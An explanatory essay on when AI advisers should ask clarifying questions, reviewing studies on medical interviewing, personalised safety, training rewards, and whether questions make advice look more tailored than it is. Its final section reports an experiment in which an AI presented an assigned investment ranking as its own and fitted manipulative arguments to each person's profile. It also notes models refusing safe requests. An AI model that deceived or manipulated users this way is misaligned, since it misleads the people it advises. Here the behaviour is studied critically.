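An adviser who doesn't ask should recommend staying, since staying has an expected value of 0 and leaving has an expected value of −2. An adviser who asks can tell users with savings to leave and users without savings to stay. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 6 more than without asking.

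If the −20 were +2 instead, perhaps because the user's partner earns enough for both of them, leaving would be the better option with or without savings. Its average value would be 6.8 whether or not the adviser asks, so asking would add nothing. The user would still be better off with savings, but the answer would not change the advice.

Good advice therefore sometimes needs no question. If the start-up wants new employees to pay a large fee before their first day, an adviser can tell the user to stay away without asking about savings or attitudes to risk. Nobody can put exact numbers on a career move, but an adviser can do the calculation roughly by imagining each likely answer and checking whether it would change the recommendation.

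A question's value also depends on how much the adviser already knows. If *p* is the probability that the user has savings, the question in the table is worth 10*p* when *p* is below two thirds and 20(1 − *p*) when it is above. It is worth most at two thirds, where leaving and staying look equally good. If the adviser is 95% sure that the user has savings, perhaps because the user mentioned them last week, the question is worth only 1.

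The same reasoning applies to values, because *c* can stand for something the user cares about. If the user would hate the start-up's long hours even with plenty of savings, a question about hours could improve the advice more than one about money.

### The cost of asking and the risk of a wrong answer

Answering a question takes time and may be unpleasant, so an adviser should subtract that burden from the question's value. If the user's burden from telling a stranger about their savings is 1 on the same scale, the question in the table is still worth 5. It would be worth −1 in the version where leaving is always better.

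Users can also give wrong answers. Suppose they correctly report whether they have savings with probability *r*, and the adviser recommends leaving whenever they say yes. The expected value is

$$0.6r \times 10 \;-\; 0.4(1-r) \times 20 \;=\; 14r - 8$$

The advice gains 10 for each user who has savings and says so, and loses 20 for each user who has none but claims to have some. It averages 6 if answers are perfectly reliable, 4.6 if they are right 90% of the time, and 2.5 if they are right 75% of the time. Below about 57%, the adviser should ignore the answer and recommend staying. An adviser who relied on answers that were right only half the time would average −1, which is worse than not asking.

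Users can mislead an adviser without lying. A user who is asked about savings might count a pension that they can't touch for twenty years. The question "How many months' rent could you pay from money you could withdraw this week?" is harder to get wrong than "Do you have savings?"

An adviser can avoid asking whether a user has savings by giving separate advice for each case. This works well when the advice depends on one fact, but every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so three facts make 8 and ten make 1,024. Asking lets the adviser skip the cases that don't apply.

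In theory, the value of information is never negative, leaving aside the time and effort of asking, because an adviser can always ignore an answer and recommend the same thing as before. But some AI models have given worse answers after asking.

### Models that did worse when they could ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used medical exam questions that normally come with a full patient record, but showed language models only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another model had the full record and played the patient. The model playing the doctor could ask it questions before choosing from a list of answers.

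The table shows how GPT-3.5, one of four models in the study, did on the larger set of questions.

| What GPT-3.5 had to go on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, with permission to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with a better rule for when to ask | 50.2% |
| The full record | 55.8% |

Letting GPT-3.5 ask questions made it less accurate. Average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions fell by 11.3% of its previous level. The models asked no questions about most patients. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things the record didn't cover.

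Besides asking irrelevant questions, GPT-3.5 failed to use helpful information it had gathered when that information was spread over a conversation. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from its conversations and rewrote the rest as an ordinary paragraph. The model's accuracy rose to 47.9%, although the paragraph contained no new facts about the patient.

The better rule made the model rate its confidence on a five-point scale before each turn and explain the rating. The model did this three times and asked another question if the average was too low. The explanations also improved the questions. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had not mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. Asking every patient the same number of questions worked less well, and accuracy dropped when that number was too high.

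Even the best version recovered only about half of the loss from not having the full record. GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models probably handle long conversations much better. But the experiment shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of an adviser, since the models asked more questions when allowed to and got more answers wrong.

### What Google's medical interviewer gained from its questions

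AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system designed to interview patients. Before each reply, the original version listed the likely diagnoses, identified missing information and rated its confidence. It then wrote a question to get the missing information. This is an informal way of looking for questions with a high value of information.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played 149 patients, and each patient had one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, without knowing which was which. Specialists who reviewed the results found AMIE's diagnoses more accurate than the doctors'.

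AMIE might have diagnosed patients more accurately than the doctors because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats. It was about as accurate with these as with its own interviews, and still more accurate than the doctors. The doctors had therefore gathered about as much useful information as AMIE, and AMIE's advantage came from interpreting it better.

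The researchers also cut the conversations short at different points and had AMIE diagnose the patient from each shortened version. Accuracy stopped improving within the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a doctor had asked the questions. Later questions might still have helped with choosing a treatment or calming a worried patient.

Doctors rarely interview patients by typing, which may have lowered their scores. In a pilot study for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), doctors scored 57.5% for history-taking by text but 77.5% by voice, while AMIE scored 78.3% both ways. Although the two were almost equal at gathering information by voice, AMIE still scored higher for reasoning and diagnosis, at 90% compared with 80%. An automated system marked these consultations and the margins of error were wide, but the pattern matches the one from 2024.

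AMIE has since interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes text chats with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a clinic in Boston. This version of AMIE summarized what it had understood and invited corrections before it gave its view, a sensible precaution against unreliable answers. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one.

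Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it, or something very close, in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. However, the doctors could run tests and had often read AMIE's interview beforehand, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent.

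The reviewers also thought it acceptable that AMIE left out family history in 43 of the 98 interviews. A checklist that took off marks for every missing topic would have penalized AMIE for skipping questions that experienced doctors considered unnecessary.

More worryingly, AMIE's confidence rose by a similar amount during its interviews whether its final list was right or wrong. A long series of questions can increase an adviser's confidence without improving the advice. It is also unclear how much the questions improved AMIE's diagnoses, because Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group of patients who received AMIE's advice without being questioned.

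### Choosing which questions to ask

Diagnosis has a right answer, unlike most decisions about careers and relationships. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models on a wider range of requests, including ones about work, money, education and relationships. In one request, an anxious 23-year-old asked whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still loved.

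Each user had a profile of ten facts, such as age, job, finances, health and emotional state. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it handled risks, how much empathy it showed and how well it fitted the user, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a safety score. The models' replies averaged 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it.

A chatbot that asked for all ten facts would exhaust most users, so Wu and colleagues looked for a way to ask only for the most useful ones. They wanted the sequence of questions *π* that solves

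$$\max_{\pi} S(q, F_\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |F_\pi| \le B$$

Here *q* is the user's request, *F*<sub>*π*</sub> is the set of facts that the sequence brings out, *S* is the expected safety score of the reply, and *B* is the largest number of facts the chatbot may ask for. The task is to find the questions that lead to the safest reply within this limit.

Testing every possible sequence of questions while the user waits would take too long, so a program tests different sequences on sample requests in advance and stores the best one for each. When a new request arrives, the chatbot looks up similar sample requests and uses their stored sequences as a guide. After each of the user's answers, the model checks whether it has enough information to reply safely, and asks another question if it does not.

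| | Safety score | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 2.86 | 0 |
| Model asks until it thinks it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a planned order of questions | 3.77 | 2.7 |

Averaged over the six models, asking fewer than three questions raised scores about three quarters as much as providing the full profile did. Most of the gain came from letting the models ask questions until they judged the information sufficient. Planning the order of the questions added only 0.21 points on average, and almost nothing for DeepSeek-7B.

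The results support asking a few well-chosen questions, but the scores do not measure whether people made better decisions. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 350 replies. But a third of the score was for empathy, and the user's emotional state was one of the most useful facts. A model that is told the user feels hopeless can acknowledge it and score higher without changing its recommendation. That may be kind, but it would not count towards the value of information for the decision.

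The method also treats every question as equally burdensome for the user, so asking about self-harm counts the same as asking their age. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. The profiles supplied every answer accurately, but real users may misjudge their finances or refuse to discuss their mental health. None of the ten facts in the profiles was about what the user valued.

### Models that have the facts but don't use them

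A model can also give poor advice when it already has the facts it needs. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for the particular user, along with a user profile that showed why. For example, a pregnant user might want to buy beer, or a user with anorexia might ask how long a person can survive without food.

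On average, the models declined only 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, declining 63.8%, but it also declined about 30% of requests that were safe for the user. Refusal is a crude test, because a good adviser might instead warn the user with anorexia or ask why they wanted to know. The models are also old. Still, asking whether a user is pregnant doesn't improve the advice if the chatbot then helps them order beer anyway.

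More recent models also have trouble using personal information. In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) invented 100 people and the traces their lives would leave in various apps. Cheaper current models scored below 60% on tasks such as tracking how a person's situation had changed, and they got fewer than 10% of the test cases right on all three attempts. The most expensive models might do better, but asking about a user's savings doesn't help an adviser that later misses that the user has spent them.

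Personal details can make a reply more dangerous. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) explains that background information can make a harmful request look legitimate.

### A trial with people's own problems

None of these experiments tested whether better-informed advice improved people's lives. The closest evidence comes from Luettgau and colleagues' trial at the UK AI Security Institute, in which people discussed their own problems with GPT-4o.

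The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight versions of GPT-4o's instructions. The versions covered every combination of three optional elements: an emphasis on safe practice, a request for specific and practical advice, and personal information about the participant.

The personal information came from questionnaires that participants filled in before the chat. These covered their background, mood, health and chosen topic. People who chose careers, for example, reported whether they felt insecure in their job and whether they had debts that worried them.

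Of the participants whose chatbot had this information, 77.7% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot lacked it. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that the advice was better, because people may also be more willing to follow bad advice if it seems to fit their lives.

Two to three weeks later, participants whose chatbot had their personal information had slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot lacked it, but no higher than the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt a little worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information probably offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem rather than providing a real benefit.

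This part of the trial tested whether having facts in advance helps, not whether asking for them does. Every version of the chatbot was also given the problem the participant wanted to discuss, and had 20 minutes to gather more information. The difference might be larger if one chatbot had details of the person's circumstances and the other had only a single short message.

The safe-practice instructions came closer to testing the view that good advice can be recognized by how the adviser gives it. They required GPT-4o to make sure it understood the problem, collect relevant information, check its understanding and make decisions jointly with the user. They had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice or on their well-being.

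That is weak evidence against the view. The shorter instructions described GPT-4o as an expert in several kinds of therapy, including person-centred counselling, which is Rogers's approach, so it may have asked plenty of questions in both conditions. The longer instructions also covered other matters, such as referring people to experts, so even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to the questions.

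A better test would randomly assign people facing real decisions to a chatbot that asks questions before giving advice or to the same chatbot giving advice without asking. Human advisers who knew each person's full circumstances could then judge the recommendations. The researchers would also need to look separately at the people whose answers changed the advice.

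## Do users want to be asked questions?

A question can improve advice only if the user is willing to answer it. People generally welcome clearly relevant questions and dislike ones that aren't. But companies often train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which can discourage even questions users would find helpful.

### When questions annoy people

Much of the evidence on annoying questions comes from search engines. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for information on set topics, such as a trip to Bellevue in Washington State. Some people saw no clarifying questions, while others saw questions above the search results, each with up to five clickable answers. For the Bellevue trip, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

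The table compares searches without questions to searches that showed questions of only one quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Positive rating for helpfulness | Relevant pages saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.9 |
| Poor | 3.00 | 22% | 2.2 |
| Middling | 3.63 | 50% | 1.6 |
| Good | 3.65 | 72% | 3.0 |

The differences in satisfaction are small compared with how much the ratings varied between people, so the helpfulness ratings are better evidence. How often people answered the questions also suggests what they thought of them. Across the whole experiment, people clicked on an answer 63% of the time when they saw a good question and 26% of the time when they saw a poor one.

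A good question did not fully make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in searches where a poor question came before a good one, compared with 3.33 where both were good. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a more negative result for middling questions, finding that they were harmful too and that people might do better with no questions than with mediocre ones.

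The number of questions seems to matter less than their relevance, at least up to a point. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested a shopping system that found products by asking users about them. People answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 66–84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Study participants may be more patient than people shopping for themselves.

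Between 12% and 17% of the shoppers' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If users were wrong about their savings that often, the question in the earlier start-up example would still be worth about 4 points, compared with 6 if every answer were right.

Chatbot users also complain about pointless questions. In a study for *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. One assistant was an ordinary model, and another was the same model instructed to ask questions. People took about 6% longer when the model had this instruction, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". But one person who used the ordinary model complained that it had agreed with nearly everything and that there had been no discussion.

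### Google's "wayfinding" study

People seem more willing to answer questions about their own health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which a total of 163 people asked chatbots about their own health concerns. The researchers were developing a "Wayfinding AI" that asks users for details they might not think to mention.

In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of a chatbot. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the version that asked questions first. One participant said it was more like talking to a doctor, and they felt more confident because the chatbot asked for more information before answering.

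The second study covered a wider range of health questions, and the chatbot gave longer answers. Its questions came at the end of some replies and in the middle of others, and only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. Some people hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet participants said they liked the long, detailed answers. A chatbot that gives thorough answers to please users can therefore cause them to miss the questions that would have improved those answers.

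After a third study of different layouts, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a column beside it. In the fourth study, 130 people tried both this version and Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which.

When participants compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it understood their goals and tailored the conversation to them. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or help in achieving their goal. They were also neutral about which chatbot they would use next time, which is perhaps the best test of whether people want to be asked questions.

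Part of the reason may be that people ask different kinds of questions. In the second study, those who preferred the ordinary model tended to say they didn't need to go into such detail about their own situation. In the fourth, people asking about the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. Conversation length did not reliably differ for other health topics. Someone who wants to know what a vaccine protects against has little reason to answer questions about themselves, but someone deciding whether to have it may have more reason to.

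The fourth study changed the questions and the layout together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its ratings also measure how helpful and personal the conversation seemed to users, not whether the information was right.

### How training on single replies penalizes questions

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read a user's message and two or more possible replies, then choose the one they think is best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

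Suppose a user asks, "Should I leave my job for a start-up?" One reply gives a page of sensible advice about savings, contracts and company finances. Another asks, "How long could you live without a salary?" The second reply hasn't helped yet, and a rater can't answer its question on the user's behalf to see what advice would follow. The rater will probably choose the page of advice, which looks complete. After many such choices, the reward model scores answers higher than questions, and the chatbot learns to answer straight away.

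Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why chatbots often guess what users mean. They present it as speculation, but some of their results support it. They took three small models that had already learned to ask clarifying questions and trained them further with a reward model based on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. This clearly improved one model's questions but made little difference to the other two.

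*CollabLLM* gives the example of a user who wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied a program, but it also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply asked how the user wanted the text split. A reward based on immediate helpfulness gave a higher score to the first reply, even though its program was wrong.

Companies can build chatbots that ask questions despite this pressure. GPT-5.2 asked too many in some of the work tasks described earlier, so its maker must have found some way to encourage questions. But a company that relies mainly on ratings of single replies will have to counteract those ratings to get a chatbot that asks questions.

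### Rewarding the outcome of the conversation

One remedy is to wait until the conversation has gone further before judging the question. Zhang and colleagues did this by simulating several users who send the same message but mean different things. Each simulated user answers the chatbot's question, and the chatbot then gives that user a final answer. The score for the question is the share of users who get the answer they wanted:

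$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here *k* is the number of users, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer user *i* wanted, and *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer they got. The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. If a chatbot names one actress, it satisfies one of them, so its reply scores 1/3. If it asks which film they mean and then answers correctly, it satisfies all three, and the question scores 1. Asking whether they like musicals would probably score no better than guessing. If all three had the same film in mind, a correct direct answer would also score 1, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, so the chatbot learns to ask only when asking helps.

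Models trained this way scored about 5 points higher than the same models trained on ratings of single replies, but still only 33 to 37 out of 100. Some of the gain may have come from hints in the simulated users' replies, since these users knew the answers they were looking for and asking raised scores even on unambiguous questions. The researchers removed any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating it.

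Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering, which was harder to learn. The version based on Llama 2 chose correctly for 53.7% of questions, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. A choice counted as correct if it matched whether people had labelled the question ambiguous.

*CollabLLM* extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a program simulates how the conversation might continue, with another model playing a user who has a particular goal. It then scores the conversation as a whole:

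$$R = \text{success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

The score rises if the user achieves the goal and if a third model rates the conversation as engaging. It falls by up to 1 point as the conversation gets longer, at a rate set by λ. The reward for a reply is the average score over the simulated continuations, so a question gets a high reward if it leads to a better result without taking too much of the user's time. In the programming example, the reply that asked a question scored far higher than the other once the simulation extended two turns ahead.

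Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with this reward and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained model did 18.5% better on average across writing, programming and maths. The gain was small in absolute terms because both models were weak. In maths, for example, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The results with real people are more impressive. The trained model, which was the third assistant in the document-writing study, raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People also finished 10.4% faster than with the ordinary model, even though the trained model asked them questions. One participant said it made them think of things they had never considered. But it still sometimes asked for the same information twice.

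The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%. At these rates, the training would add more unnecessary clarifying questions than useful ones if fewer than about a third of users' questions were ambiguous.

Neither method would transfer easily to advice, because both need a way to tell whether the conversation succeeded. In these experiments, the researchers had the right answer, a set of tests for the program, or a finished article to compare with the user's document. Nobody has an equivalent for the start-up question. A company could reward the model when the user is satisfied at the end of the conversation, but users can be very satisfied with bad advice.

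### When models assume that users want a fast answer

Chatbots may also skip questions because they misjudge what the user wants from the conversation. Cheng and colleagues tested this with personal requests that models had answered decisively, with an interpretation, a decision or a finished piece of writing. Before replying, each model had to choose whether the user wanted a fast answer, wanted to learn, or wanted to work the matter out themselves.

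GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fast answer in 49–58% of cases, while four small open models chose it in 0–8%. The larger models may have been more realistic, since someone who asks for an email to their professor probably does want it quickly. But what a model assumes the user wants affects its advice. Models replied less decisively when the researchers told them that the user wanted to work things out, and more decisively when told that the user wanted a fast answer.

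The researchers also retrained the four small models on pairs of replies, marking the less decisive reply in each pair as the better one. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, but a reward model scored their replies lower. Further training with that reward model might therefore remove the questions.

People's preferences depended on what the researchers asked them to consider. In an experiment with 198 raters, each person compared ten pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. One group chose the reply they would prefer, and picked the less decisive one 46% of the time. Another group chose the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and picked the less decisive one 53% of the time.

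Both figures are close to an even split, so they are evidence of a slight difference in preferences rather than strong demand for either kind of reply. The raters were also judging replies to other people's questions, so when a reply asked for more information, they could not provide it and see the resulting advice. This is also the main weakness of ordinary training data.

### Asking without making the user wait

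A chatbot can avoid some of this conflict by giving a provisional answer along with the question. For example, it could tell the start-up user, "I'd wait until you have six months' expenses saved. How many months could you cover now?" Users in a hurry can use that answer, and others can reply to get a better one. Google's two-column layout works in a similar way.

This design works only if people notice the question, so the answer should be short and the question should come last. Asking one thing at a time also helps, since Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had trouble giving concise answers to two questions in one. The main risk is that users will act on the provisional answer and ignore the question. That may not matter much if the answer is "wait", but a provisional diet plan could harm the teenager recovering from anorexia, so the chatbot should ask first in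 a case like that.

Another option is to give separate advice for each case: "If you could manage for six months without a salary, the move is a reasonable risk. If not, ask for a later start date." This takes no extra turn, and the user doesn't have to reveal their savings. It should also do better with raters, because it looks complete. But users have to judge which case applies to them, and if there are many cases they may miss their own, since participants in Google's second study tended to skim long replies.

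Ready-made options make questions quicker to answer. A chatbot might ask how long the user's savings would last and offer "less than three months", "three to six months" and "more than six months". *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a car. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options that stated a benefit and a drawback. Compared with people who got an answer straight away, they were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they checked its answer less carefully.

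Multiple-choice questions work better for asking about circumstances than about values. Most people can find their savings in a list of ranges, but a list of reasons for staying in a job might include salary, security and colleagues but omit the loyalty that mattered to the client in the counselling example. An open question such as "What would be hardest about leaving?" takes longer to answer, but it doesn't limit the user to the reasons the chatbot listed.

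## Can questions and option lists make advice look more tailored than it is?

A chatbot can ask about a user's savings, set out three options and then recommend what it would have recommended to anyone. The user sees the questions and the list but can't tell whether the answers changed the advice. The more often untailored advice also comes with questions and options, the less the user should trust them as signs of tailoring.

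### When a sign is informative

Economists study this problem with signalling theory, which Spence (1973) introduced in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see whether they have a degree. If able people find studying easier, the higher pay that comes with a degree may be worth the effort only for them. The employer can then treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

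The same reasoning applies to advisers. Write *b* for what an adviser gains by looking good, and *c* for what it costs them to show the sign. The sign separates good advisers from poor ones if

$$c_{\text{good}} < b < c_{\text{poor}}$$

Asking questions can distinguish good advisers from poor ones only if it is worth the effort for good advisers and not for poor ones. For a human adviser, asking questions takes time. A careful adviser uses the answers to improve the advice, while an adviser who sells everyone the same fund gains only the client's goodwill. A chatbot can write a question in a second whether or not it will use the answer. Companies that train chatbots do have a reason to avoid questions, because some raters prefer immediate answers, but those raters penalize good and poor chatbots alike, so this doesn't help users tell them apart.

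Bayes' rule shows how much a user can learn from being asked. Write *G* for "the adviser is good" and *A* for "the adviser asks about my circumstances":

$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

The chance that an adviser who asks questions is good equals the share of all advisers who are good and ask, divided by the share who ask. Suppose half of all advisers are good and 90% of the good ones ask. The table shows how this chance changes with the share of poor advisers who also ask.

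| Poor advisers who ask | Chance the adviser is good if they ask | Chance the adviser is good if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

When few poor advisers ask, a question is good evidence. Once 80% of them ask, it raises the user's confidence only from 50% to 53%, although the good advisers are behaving exactly as before. An adviser who asks nothing still looks doubtful in that case, because good advisers rarely skip the questions. (These figures assume that poor advisers have learned only to ask. If asking also improved their advice, some of them would no longer be poor.)

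The content of the question also matters. An adviser can ask "What matters most to you?" without knowing anything about start-ups, because the question suits almost any request. Asking "Does your contract stop you from joining a competitor?" takes some knowledge of what can go wrong. If 60% of good advisers and 10% of poor ones ask about the contract, then being asked raises the chance that an adviser is good from 50% to 86%.

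Something similar has happened to cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) applies Spence's theory to language models. Employers used to learn something about applicants from a carefully written application because it took time and effort to write, but language models have made such writing easy. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when the job site Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers.

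Those employers started paying more attention to applicants' work histories, which are harder to produce on demand. Someone asking a chatbot about a job offer has no comparable record to check, but they can change the details they give and see whether the advice changes.

### Advisers who collect answers and make little use of them

Human advisers had this problem long before chatbots. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) analysed the accounts of about 581,000 clients of 5,920 Canadian financial advisers. Advisers recorded each new client's risk tolerance, investment horizon, income, wealth and financial knowledge on a "Know Your Client" form. The paper examined how well this information predicted the share of the client's money in equities, which are riskier than bonds.

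The answers did matter, since clients with the lowest tolerance for risk had 40% in equities on average and those with the highest had 80%. But everything the researchers knew about the clients, including their age and sex, explained only 13% of the variation between portfolios. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. A client who gave the same answers but moved from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th could expect to have 20 percentage points more in equities.

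Many of the advisers invested through their own firms, and their own portfolios predicted their clients' portfolios better than anything else. Clients might have chosen advisers who thought as they did, so the researchers looked at people who had changed advisers and found that the adviser still made a large difference. These advisers may have believed that what suited them would suit their clients. But a client who had just answered a page of questions had good reason to think that the portfolio reflected the answers.

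Some automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, have asked clients questions and then left the answers out of their assessment of the client's attitude to risk. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, reports this finding from a study of 13 robo-advisers in Germany, the UK and the US that used data from 2016. These questions may have another purpose, such as collecting data for marketing, but clients have no way of knowing that.

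### What questions do to the user's own checking

Questions can make people less careful even when the assistant uses the answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this in their trial of 180 participants, half of whom answered two clarifying questions before they got a recommendation. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and arranging its installation.

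Every decision had three parts, and each part paired a fixed requirement with a preference that the person could choose. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but people could decide whether to fit it themselves or have someone do it. The researchers prepared all the replies in advance. Each person received one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty reply might recommend a lock that the person could fit themselves, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

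The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the error by comparing the two texts. The table shows how the groups differed.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
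| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the faulty replies, but also more of the correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so the questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good replies from bad. Those who had answered questions also named the planted error less often, in 30% of faulty replies compared with 38%, but that difference could be due to chance.

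People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more flawed replies than people who had answered none, mostly when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of replies with an error in such a part and 43% of replies with an error in the part that no question had covered, which is not much more than the 39% accepted by people who had answered no questions.

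Suppose the start-up user mentions that they can't begin before March. The chatbot asks whether they would prefer a higher salary or more shares, and they choose shares. It then suggests offering to start in January in return for more shares. The user sees that the advice reflects their choice of shares and may not notice that it ignores their start date.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or they may see their own preference in the reply and stop reading closely. The trial can't distinguish between these, because the replies did follow the preferences people had stated. People who had answered questions got replies that suited them better and asked for changes on grounds of taste less often (after 11% of replies, compared with 19%), so it was reasonable for them to accept more of the correct replies. Testing the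 effect of questions whose answers are ignored would require a third group, who answered the questions and then got replies that didn't use their answers.

The decisions were also imaginary, and people might read more carefully if they had to live with the lock. But good habits did not obviously protect them, since 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. Trust ratings were about the same in both groups, so the questions did not work by making the assistant seem more trustworthy in general. Yet 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final reply more.

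Questions may also earn goodwill for the person who asks them. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) studied speed dates and online chats between strangers. People who asked more questions, especially follow-up questions, were better liked, and their partners saw them as more attentive and understanding. Nobody in these conversations was giving advice, and people may react differently to a machine. But a chatbot's questions could have the same effect, and users would then feel goodwill toward it before seeing any advice.

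### Arguments fitted to the person

A more troubling possibility is that an assistant uses what it knows about someone to persuade them to accept a recommendation it had already chosen. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) set up this situation in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, where they asked 240 American adults with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The data came from real companies with their names removed, and the researchers had picked companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order.

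Participants then discussed their rankings with an AI based on GPT-5.4. The researchers had assigned it one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought or needed, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgment. For half of the participants, the AI also had a profile with their age, job, income, household, location and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. It might tell someone who valued security that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

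Afterwards, participants ranked the companies again. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments were the same for everyone.

| | Standard arguments | Arguments fitted to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35% | 59% |
| Felt that the advice was tailored (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Felt that the AI had influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
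| Rated the quality of its replies (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Tailoring the arguments to each person made people much more likely to change their rankings, and on average their rankings moved closer to the AI's. People noticed the tailoring and felt its influence, but their opinion of the AI hardly changed. They did not think it was right more often, nor did they trust it less. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed this influence.

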